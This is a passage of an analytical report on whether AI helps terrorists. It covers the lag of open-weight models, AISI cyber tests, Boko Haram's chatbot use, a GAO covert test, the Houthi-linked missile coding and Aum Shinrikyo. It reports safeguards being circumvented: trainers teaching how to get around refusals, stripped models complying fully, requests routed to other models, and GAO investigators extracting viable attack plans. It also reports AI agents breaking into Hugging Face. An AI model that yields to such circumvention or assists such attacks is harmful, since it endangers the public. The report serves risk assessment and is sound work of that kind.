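Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by three months on average, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI repeated the estimate for January to May 2026 and got four months, or 8 points.

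For each day in the period, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as level with the other if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

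This rule favors open models, because one that is probably worse can still count as level. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The two-point difference is small given the uncertainty, so the rule may treat them as level, but on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. If Edwards and Emberson had required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag would have been six months. That fits the 8-point gap better, since OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of about 8 points.

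Even six months may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares the two and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of this difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. CAISI (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

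For this scenario, a test of one dangerous skill is more informative than a general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which is from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were suited to a beginner with technical training, and the hardest usually take a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

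AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. An attack on the main network takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even then. AISI considers these results weaker evidence because they come from only a few networks. But a small group would want a model that can carry out a long attack without expert help, and these tests resemble that more closely than the short tasks do.

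| Who measured it | Open models | What the test covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | general capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | best available, January to May 2026 | general capability | 4 (6 on a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general capability | about 8 |
| AISI | released January to September 2025 | cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | short cyber tasks | 5 |
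| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | just under 7 |

The lag has shrunk since 2025 by AISI's figures but grown slightly by Epoch AI's. Either trend could change. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. An October 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on a cyber version of the index.

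In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Despite this lower average, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), about what the best models achieve in one attempt. However, a single success is weak evidence for that rate, and the simulated network had no defenders. On a real network, the early failures might alert defenders to the group.

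### What a few months are worth

To turn a lag into a difference in capability, suppose that the length of task the best model can complete doubles every *D* months, and that open models trail by *L* months. The best open model can then do what the best model overall could do *L* months ago, so it handles tasks

2^(−*L*/*D*)

times as long. With *L* = 4 and *D* = 4 this is one half, and with *L* = 7 it is about 0.30. If the best model could manage tasks that take a person 20 hours, the open model would manage tasks of ten hours or six.

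These numbers are only illustrative, because lag and doubling time come from different measures and the four-month doubling time is an assumption. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier put the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months, and at that rate a seven-month lag gives 0.55. The same lag is therefore a bigger handicap when the frontier moves faster. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it understates the gap just after a jump like the one in April 2026.

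A model far behind the best can still be dangerous. In another October 2026 entry on its page, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. A group only needs a model good enough for its plan, and any plan possible with today's best closed model will probably be possible with an open one some months later.

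The lag does give defenders a head start, which the timing condition *p* + *e* < *W* can take into account. Let *d* be the number of months defenders need to prepare for a capability, counted from when a closed model first has it. A group that relies on open weights gets the capability *L* months after that date, so its response window is *W* = *d* − *L*, or zero if *L* is larger than *d*. The condition becomes

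*p* + *e* < *d* − *L*.

If defenders need a year to respond, a four-month lag leaves the group eight months to prepare and carry out its attack, and an eight-month lag leaves it four. A thief who took the closed model on the first day would have all twelve. These figures hold only if defenders notice the capability and start work on it immediately, which they may not.

### Why the leaders get there first

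Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a simple model to explain how a capability can spread to more and more people while the richest developers stay ahead. A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of computing operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

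performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same money buys better performance every year. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. The same improvements also make a given level of performance cheaper every year, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

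The same improvements produce both effects, so the access effect doesn't by itself let anyone overtake the leaders. Pilz and colleagues imagine a new capability that requires a certain level of performance. A developer with a huge budget reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and by the time an individual can afford it, the large developer is well past it. In practice, the leaders have also widened the gap by increasing their budgets faster than others and keeping many of their best techniques secret.

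A group that had to train its own model would wait much longer than the four to eight months by which open-weight models trail. Pilz and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together these rates halve the cost of training every six and a half months. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, and at this rate the cost would take more than three and a half years to fall to $1 million, though the rate for language models may differ. Open weights arrive sooner because a developer with a large budget pays for the training and then gives away the weights, which, as Pilz and colleagues point out, gets everyone else past the investment barrier.

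By the time a group that hopes to be first downloads a model, everyone else can download it too, and the leading developers have something better. The group can therefore hardly be first against an opponent who already uses an equal or better system. It would need either unprepared victims or a kind of attack that such a system does little to defend against.

Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some specialised biological models also need little computing power, which makes large budgets much less of an advantage. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3. The leaders could also lose their advantage where performance reaches a ceiling and extra spending no longer makes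 a model more useful. Finally, developers may overlook a dangerous capability until after they release a model, and defenders would then lose their head start.

### When the model refuses, and when it can't

Someone who downloads a model also gets the safeguards its developer trained into it. To find out how well such safeguards work against terrorists, the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they refused at first but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave usable uplift.

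Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the open models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, these two cannot account for much of the overall result. Even if all their answers counted as uplift, the other 25 models would still have given uplift in about 28% of responses.

Hadley (2026), who directs the organisation that built the benchmark, regards all these figures as lower bounds in *Guardrails Under Test*, because the testers asked each question once and never persisted after a refusal. A persistent user could probably get more out of the models. But the figures are not lower bounds on how much the answers would help in practice, because graders compared the text with automated web search results rather than having people attempt a task, as an uplift study does. The test also covered only 26 of the roughly 150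 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

A group can choose which model to use, so the two stripped models matter more to this scenario than the average refusal rate. Closed models did not consistently rank above open ones in the benchmark, but only an open model lets its user remove the safeguards, as CAISI noted when it tested GLM-5.2. According to Hadley, a stripped model may perform measurably worse than the original, and nobody has shown publicly whether the newest and largest models resist stripping.

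Size is another obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). If each takes one byte, the model would fill 35 of the 80-gigabyte chips in RAND's example. A funded group could rent that many, but a person at home could not. Hadley fears that somebody will offer a stripped model of this size as an online service from a permissive country. Customers would then need no hardware, but they would have to trust an operator who might log their requests or report them. The lag is longer for a group that wants to use its own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

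Terrorism researchers disagree about how much any of this will matter. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) finds limited evidence that such tools significantly improve terrorists' operations, although they can make some activities more efficient. It also argues, in Hadley's summary, that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts nearly all of this but thinks it supports his own concern, because a stripped model on private hardware has those qualities and is also hard to detect. Both positions concern typical terrorism. If Hadley is right, we should expect more attacks and better-planned ones, but a preference for cheap and simple tools doesn't make a group more likely to attempt something that changes what states can do.

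### The case for open release

Supporters first point out that open weights let outside researchers study how a model works inside, which they can't do through a developer's app. AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, depends on this. It also matters for the control condition, because methods for understanding a model help people find out whether it does what they intend. Pilz and colleagues mention structured access as a possible compromise, where a developer lets chosen researchers examine a model without publishing its weights. This would allow some of the same scrutiny, but the developer would decide who gets access.

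Open models can also help defenders, though people were already arguing in 2015 about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than the organisations they attack. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face employs AI engineers, so its experience is weak evidence of how well hospitals could defend themselves.

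The argument about power is that closed models let a few companies, and the governments they answer to, decide who may use the most capable systems. Despite his worries, Hadley considers open models among the most valuable developments in AI, partly because a country that will never have a leading developer can run one on its own computers and under its own laws. The provider cannot later change or withdraw the model. For anyone who fears AI-enabled tyranny more than terrorism, this lack of central control may be the strongest reason for open release. But it would also let a terrorist group keep using a model after everyone had realised how dangerous it was.

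Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use, which again helps both defenders and attackers. At advertised prices, one long attempt to break into AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices let a small charity test its network for much less money, but also let a small group of attackers make many more attempts to break in.

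Asking how much risk a particular release adds would narrow much of the disagreement. If a comparable model is already available to download, the release adds little risk and may still bring considerable benefits to researchers and businesses. If the new model is well ahead of every other open one, its release shortens the lag for everybody at once, and releasing a frontier model's weights on its first day would reduce the lag to zero. Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models. Hadley proposes that developers try to remove their own safeguards before release and withhold a highly capable model if they succeed.

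Such restraint has a limited effect unless all the leading open developers practise it, because the lag depends on the most capable open model, whoever releases it. In the 2026 cyber tests, the leading open developers were Chinese companies, so the measured lag would have been the same even if American developers had kept all their weights private.

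## What a terrorist group has done with AI: Boko Haram

Former Boko Haram members say that the group's fighters used commercial chatbots, with paid subscriptions supplied by foreign trainers. As far as anyone has reported, the group has not stolen or downloaded a frontier model. The testimony appears in *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a July 2026 study by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members. Most of the details below come from *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, a review of the full 93-page study by the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times.

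The insurgency, now in its 17th year, has killed more than 35,000 people and driven over two million from their homes. Boko Haram's two rival factions are the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which has kept its links with Islamic State, and JAS. Juelich spoke to people from both. ADF Magazine describes them as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. If so, they were describing the AI models of 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than those of 2026.

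### Trainers, units and tasks

Boko Haram began using AI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. Former commanders said that Islamic State fighters from abroad introduced it. The trainers used a projector to show selected commanders how to question a chatbot, and taught them to get around its refusals. They also handed out laptops with privacy software and arranged accounts with several companies. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

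Both factions then set up AI units, which included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Fighters brought their questions to the unit, whose members put them to a chatbot and passed on the answers. A former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people working in a solar-powered room (NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*). Juelich told the news agency AFP that terrorists had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers thought, and that Boko Haram had "really institutionalised it" (eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

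One former ISWAP commander said the group used AI mainly to learn about guns and bombs, improve surveillance, and turn ideas for attacks into workable plans. Others mentioned drones, supplies, the group's own security, and captured weapons that nobody knew how to operate. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* notes that members used AI before, during and after their operations. In one account, a commander uploaded pictures from an ongoing battle to ChatGPT and sent his men new instructions. The group also used chatbots to work out why attacks had failed. When Nigerian troops dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle assaults, the group asked chatbots for a way across.

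A competent officer or mechanic could probably have solved most of these problems, but an insurgent group has few such people and loses some of them in the fighting. Anyone in the AI unit could ask a chatbot at any hour.

In an unusually specific account, a former ISWAP member said the group used to send 200 fighters on an attack and might lose 60 of them, but learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. This would be a large gain if the small raids achieved as much as the big ones, but the member did not claim that they did. The commanders might also have learned to send fewer fighters from their losses, without a chatbot.

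### How far to trust the testimony

Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost ten years, and she says this is why people would talk to her at all. She interviewed each person about twice on average, so she could return to anything that seemed doubtful. Members of two rival factions told similar stories, which makes it less likely that one group invented them.

However, Premium Times found that many of the study's central claims could not be independently verified, a limitation that Juelich acknowledges. She had no chat records or forensic evidence. Everyone she interviewed had left the group, and people who leave may exaggerate what they know to seem worth listening to, or credit foreigners and machines with their own work. Commanders and specialists were also the most likely to have used AI, so their accounts are a poor guide to how many ordinary fighters benefited.

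Press reports disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024. Juelich (2026), who is in a position to know, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. By her dates, the interviewees were recalling events from one to three years earlier.

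A more serious gap for this scenario is that nobody has measured how much AI helped the group. The study documents former members' belief that AI made them more effective, but Juelich cautions that it cannot establish whether they were right. The trainers who arrived with the AI presumably knew something about fighting, so their own advice might explain any better attacks after 2023. Comparing units that had trainers and AI with units that had only trainers, before and after 2023, could separate the two effects, but no such comparison exists.

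The interviews may also miss some of AI's failures. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." But Juelich could not have interviewed anyone who died after following a wrong answer about explosives. Another former member said the group believed AI "knows everything", and someone who believes this is likely to credit AI with successes and blame failures on other things.

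The developers could settle some of these questions because they hold the chat records. Premium Times found no indication in the study of whether anyone had asked the developers to comment. *Boko Haram's AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* reports only that major technology companies say they have strengthened their protections against misuse, which leaves open whether Boko Haram had accounts. The companies might not know, since the trainers set the group up with tools that hide a user's location.

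### Ordinary accounts and conventional weapons

Boko Haram acquired AI only in a weak sense, by paying for subscriptions. This let it use leading models without the skills or money that RAND, in its security levels, assumes a thief has. But the developers could in principle have spotted its requests and closed its accounts. It is not known whether any of them did. The public learned of the group's AI use about three years after it began, although intelligence services may have known earlier.

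The group used six products from two countries, so closing its accounts at one company would have achieved little. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports calls for the United States and China to act together on terrorists' use of chatbots. Switching between models can also be automated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform, unconnected with Boko Haram, that served virologists in countries where Claude is not available. Its developer built it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

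On the control condition, the testimony suggests that trained users got what they wanted from the chatbots despite the safeguards. This is a fairly easy test of control, because a person decides whether to act on each answer, and a bad answer does limited damage if somebody recognises it. A group that wanted AI to carry out a long operation with little supervision would depend much more on the system following instructions.

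Nothing in the study suggests that AI has had a strategic effect. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but that the group's use of AI remains conventional. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some said that the group had considered such weapons, which could mean anything from a conversation to a search for materials. The conflict has killed about 2,000 people a year on average, so reluctance to kill is unlikely to be holding the group back. It may lack the skills and materials. It also wants to rule north-east Nigeria, and has little use for a weapon that would make the region uninhabitable.

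In an article reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich agrees that these cases have not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks. But she objects to dismissing them, because small gains can build up until a group can do something new. Her example is Boko Haram's use of drones. Former members said that AI played an important part in learning to use them as weapons. This is a real change for Boko Haram and for the soldiers it attacks. But dozens of other armed groups could already deploy drones by 2023, so AI seems to have helped Boko Haram catch up with them rather than surpass them.

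### A government test of four chatbots

The former members' claim that they could get around the safeguards is easier to check than their claim about results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the developers. It published its findings on 18 November as *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. The GAO used the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok then available, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*.

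GAO investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to plan a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that all four chatbots triggered safeguards, such as refusals, but that the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts, GAO concluded that the resulting plans were "largely viable".

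Four successes out of four is a small sample, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Suppose that each chatbot has the same chance *q* of giving way within 12 hours, and that the tests are independent. The probability of four successes is then

*q*^4,

which is at least 5% whenever *q* is above about 0.47. The result is therefore compatible with safeguards that hold about half the time. That would still be little protection against a group with accounts at all four companies, because it needs only one of them to give way. With *q* = 0.47, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.53^4, or about 92%.

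The test is good evidence that a patient user can get past the safeguards, and it complements Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which asked each question only once. It is much weaker evidence that AI makes attacks easier to plan, because the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that Anthropic questioned whether AI had any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

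The chatbots also made mistakes, including inaccurate maps, answers that overlooked physical barriers, and a proposed date that did not match the event it was supposed to coincide with. An attacker might notice such errors by visiting the place, though a careless one might not. GAO did not assess whether an actual attack would succeed, and it modified some of its checks for safety. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes GAO's conclusion that malicious actors with these plans "could have caused grave harm" to the country. That may be true, but they would also have needed materials, people and luck. As for the timing condition, 12 hours of planning is only a small part of a group's preparation.

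OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. It also reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The test is also lenient, because a real user who is refused will try another wording. Google pointed out that the investigators had tested earlier models. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said they had since added protections.

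The companies' monitoring seems to have been slow or hard to interpret. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

### Rocket software in Yemen

Juelich's article suggests that the search for accuracy might also explain why the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, used Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. Claude Code is Anthropic's AI programming tool. The Houthis also appear in the full title of *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), an analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

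GNET and JNS both rely on Anthropic's report of September 2026, which does not name the Houthis. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* confirms that the report names none of the parties. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* quotes the report's description of a "cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen". GNET places the cell in an area under Houthi control, and JNS thinks the cell's work on a long-range missile points to the Houthis, who have fired ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The two outlets are probably right, but Anthropic did not itself report a Houthi link.

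The Houthis govern territory and have Iran's support, so they resemble a state more than a sect or a small cell. If the cell in this case was Houthi and built a guided rocket with AI, that would be only weak evidence that an isolated group could do it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cell worked on three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile variants. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, according to GNET, with separate copies writing code, doing research and checking the work. This is closer to the kind of control the scenario requires than Boko Haram's questions and answers were, because the copies carried out parts of a larger project.

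The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working device. GNET argues that commercial AI can overcome the shortage of experts that has kept such groups from advanced weapons. The case supports the claim that AI can make up for a shortage of programmers, but doesn't show that it can do so for test facilities, good components or experienced rocket engineers. The apparent failure isn't strong evidence that it can't, because early tests of new rockets often fail.

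Anthropic banned the accounts and informed its partners, but by then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. A developer that withdraws access to a model cannot take back software already written with the model's help. This makes an account more valuable to an attacker than the comparison with stolen weights suggests, because a group may only need access for long enough to build its tools. Bans also do not always last, and the operator of the virologists' platform was back within days.

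Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they are not typical of misuse. None of the weapons cases involved its stronger Fable and Mythos models. GNET sees a wider pattern among non-state groups, but the evidence for it is thin so far. It points to a freelance team in Russia that used Claude to develop software for armed drones. Anthropic also judged that this team was not a state entity, but its members claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry, among others. Of the six conventional-weapons cases in the report, three were in China and two in Russia, and several involved people with apparent or claimed ties to state military work.

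### Conservative about weapons, quick to adopt chatbots

Many terrorism researchers expect AI to change terrorism only gradually. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) says it expects the change to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". CSIS notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. These weapons are dependable, and a group considering investing in a complex AI system has to compare it with methods it already knows work. CSIS adds that many groups are short of resources and divided into factions, and that their members are not usually elite scientists.

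Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin take a similar view in their paper on generative AI. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said in the Modern Ghana article that AI was less likely to lead to new types of attack than to make groups better at what they already do. Broekaert and Clarke describe the limits of the "pandemonium" narrative about AI and Islamic State in a piece for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, but still call AI a novel and dangerous tool for terrorists.

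Boko Haram's choice of weapons fits the sceptics' account well. After more than a year of using some of the most advanced software available, its former members still talked about guns, bombs, motorcycles and small drones. They wanted AI to make these work better. Commanders and technical specialists would probably have known if AI had pushed the group towards exotic weapons, but they said the group had only considered them.

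The speed of adoption fits CSIS's argument about organisations much less well. Boko Haram is poor and divided and has few scientists, so we would expect a slow and patchy start. The former members say the group instead began using AI within months of ChatGPT's release, and that both factions later created units for it. Islamic State's loose network seems to have helped, because trainers from several countries could carry the new skills to a distant affiliate.

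Both observations make sense if we distinguish weapons from sources of advice. Chatbots are cheap, need no technical training and answer questions in ordinary language, so even a conservative group has little reason to wait before using them. Terrorists have adopted other useful inventions in the same way. Dynamite, invented in 1867, was sold to mines and quarries before terrorists used it as a weapon. CSIS's comparison with proven alternatives applies mainly to expensive systems that a group would have to build or learn to operate, not to a chatbot subscription.

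It is also unclear how typical Boko Haram is. Juelich has called for similar research on other Islamic State affiliates, groups linked to al-Qaeda and non-jihadist organisations to find out whether her findings reflect a wider trend. ISWAP had trainers who brought equipment and accounts, but many groups have no such patrons.

The sceptics' case is strongest as a claim about how most groups behave. It gives reason to expect fewer groups to try for a strategic weapon, but it doesn't rule out an exception like Aum Shinrikyo. It also relies on evidence from a time when unfamiliar weapons were hard to make and likely to fail. By CSIS's reasoning, groups choose guns and bombs because they are dependable, so that choice could change if AI made a deadlier weapon dependable too. Neither the interviews nor the GAO test measured uplift, so they don't show whether AI is close to doing that.

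## From knowledge to a mass-casualty weapon: Aum Shinrikyo and a laboratory trial

Unlike Boko Haram, Aum Shinrikyo built and used a weapon of mass destruction. The Japanese sect spent millions of dollars on biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. Its history shows how far a non-state group could get with money, scientists and determination, but without AI.

Most of what outsiders know about the sect's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, led the team. According to CNAS (2011), the first edition was based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, adds in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned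 these people closely about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

The former leaders were describing events from more than ten years earlier, and some were on death row, so their accounts call for some caution. But Danzig and colleagues could check part of the story against samples the police had collected, whereas Juelich had no physical evidence for what former Boko Haram members told her.

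### A sect that wanted to hasten the apocalypse

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek thinks the last change followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

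By then its members had already killed a follower who wanted to leave, as well as a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. Bleek argues that these murders made later crimes easier and kept the inner circle from leaving, since people who had taken part in a murder could not safely leave. About a dozen leaders eventually committed crimes themselves, including the biological and chemical attacks. Ordinary members helped in the weapons facilities, often probably without knowing the facilities' purpose.

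The sect tried to spread botulinum toxin, and later anthrax, at targets including two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a newspaper investigation that counted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed. Apparently nobody fell ill. One member fell into a vat of what was supposed to be botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms.

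Aum succeeded with sarin, a nerve agent, which it released in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll in Tokyo alone at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

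Aum's programme cost millions of dollars and took about five years, but it killed only twenty people. Boko Haram's insurgency, which relies mostly on guns and bombs, kills far more in an average year. The danger may have been greater than the toll suggests, because investigators concluded after the subway attack that Aum could have made thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. Police arrested Asahara and other leaders soon after the attack, so nobody learned what the sect would have done with more time.

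### Why the biological weapons failed

Bleek thinks the sect most likely failed because it never had a dangerous agent. But he considers the failure "over determined": if Aum had overcome this obstacle, another would probably have stopped it. This matters for any estimate of what AI could add, because the chance of a successful attack is found by multiplying together the chances of getting through each stage, as with the three claims in the forum essay.

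Suppose an attack has four stages, and a group that reaches any stage has a 10% chance of completing it. The whole attack then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If an adviser raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold, to 9 in 10,000. With help that raises all four to 90%, it reaches 66%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large improvement at one stage can leave the overall risk small, and why the risk could rise steeply if AI came to help at every stage.

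Aum lacked hands-on skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the report. He thought chemical weapons were easier because a person with the right training can follow a recipe. Seiichi Endo, the sect's leading biologist, had studied viruses and had little experience with bacteria. Researchers call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down.

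The sect was also badly organised. Its leaders ran their own pet projects and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. When they tested their supposed toxin on mice, the mice stayed healthy, but the sect went ahead with its attacks. Bleek describes leaders with short attention spans and little interest in technical difficulties. The same people who worked on anthrax were fascinated by plasma guns and earthquake machines.

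Secrecy also hindered Aum, which avoided legitimate suppliers because they might have helped investigators trace an attack. In autumn 1990 the police, who did not know about the weapons, arrested three of the sect's leaders for fraud in a land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not seriously resume biological work until 1992. The arrests had this effect even though Danzig and colleagues call the police's pursuit of the sect remarkably lax.

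Danzig found it striking that Aum kept returning to biology despite these failures. A later group might be just as persistent and more competent.

### Which obstacles an AI adviser could remove

An AI adviser would probably have helped Endo most with the gaps in his training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that experts may use AI as a bridge into neighbouring fields. A virologist who has to work with bacteria is a good example. A model on the sect's own computers would also have let him get advice without revealing the secret to an outsider.

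It is less clear that AI would have fixed the sect's bad organisation. Asahara could have asked a chatbot whether his deputies' claims were plausible, and a frank answer might have saved him years. But the sect had not acted on tests on mice that contradicted those claims, so it might have ignored a chatbot's advice too.

AI could have done little to help Aum Shinrikyo with materials, buildings or the police. In a 2026 RAND interview, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, because an attacker would still have to obtain materials and turn them into a working weapon. Researchers at the University of Cambridge similarly describe moving from a design to the physical world as a significant pinch point, because a weapon needs repeated physical testing.

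Experts disagree most about hands-on skill. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, thinks AI can already substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say that tacit knowledge covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience offers much less protection than people assume.

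Jia and colleagues put sterile technique among the skills that take weeks to learn, but Aum had years and a trained scientist and still had persistent problems with contamination. Perhaps hands-on skill is harder to acquire than they think, or perhaps nobody in the sect had the patience to practise. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a more disciplined group would not have the problem.

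### A trial with 153 beginners

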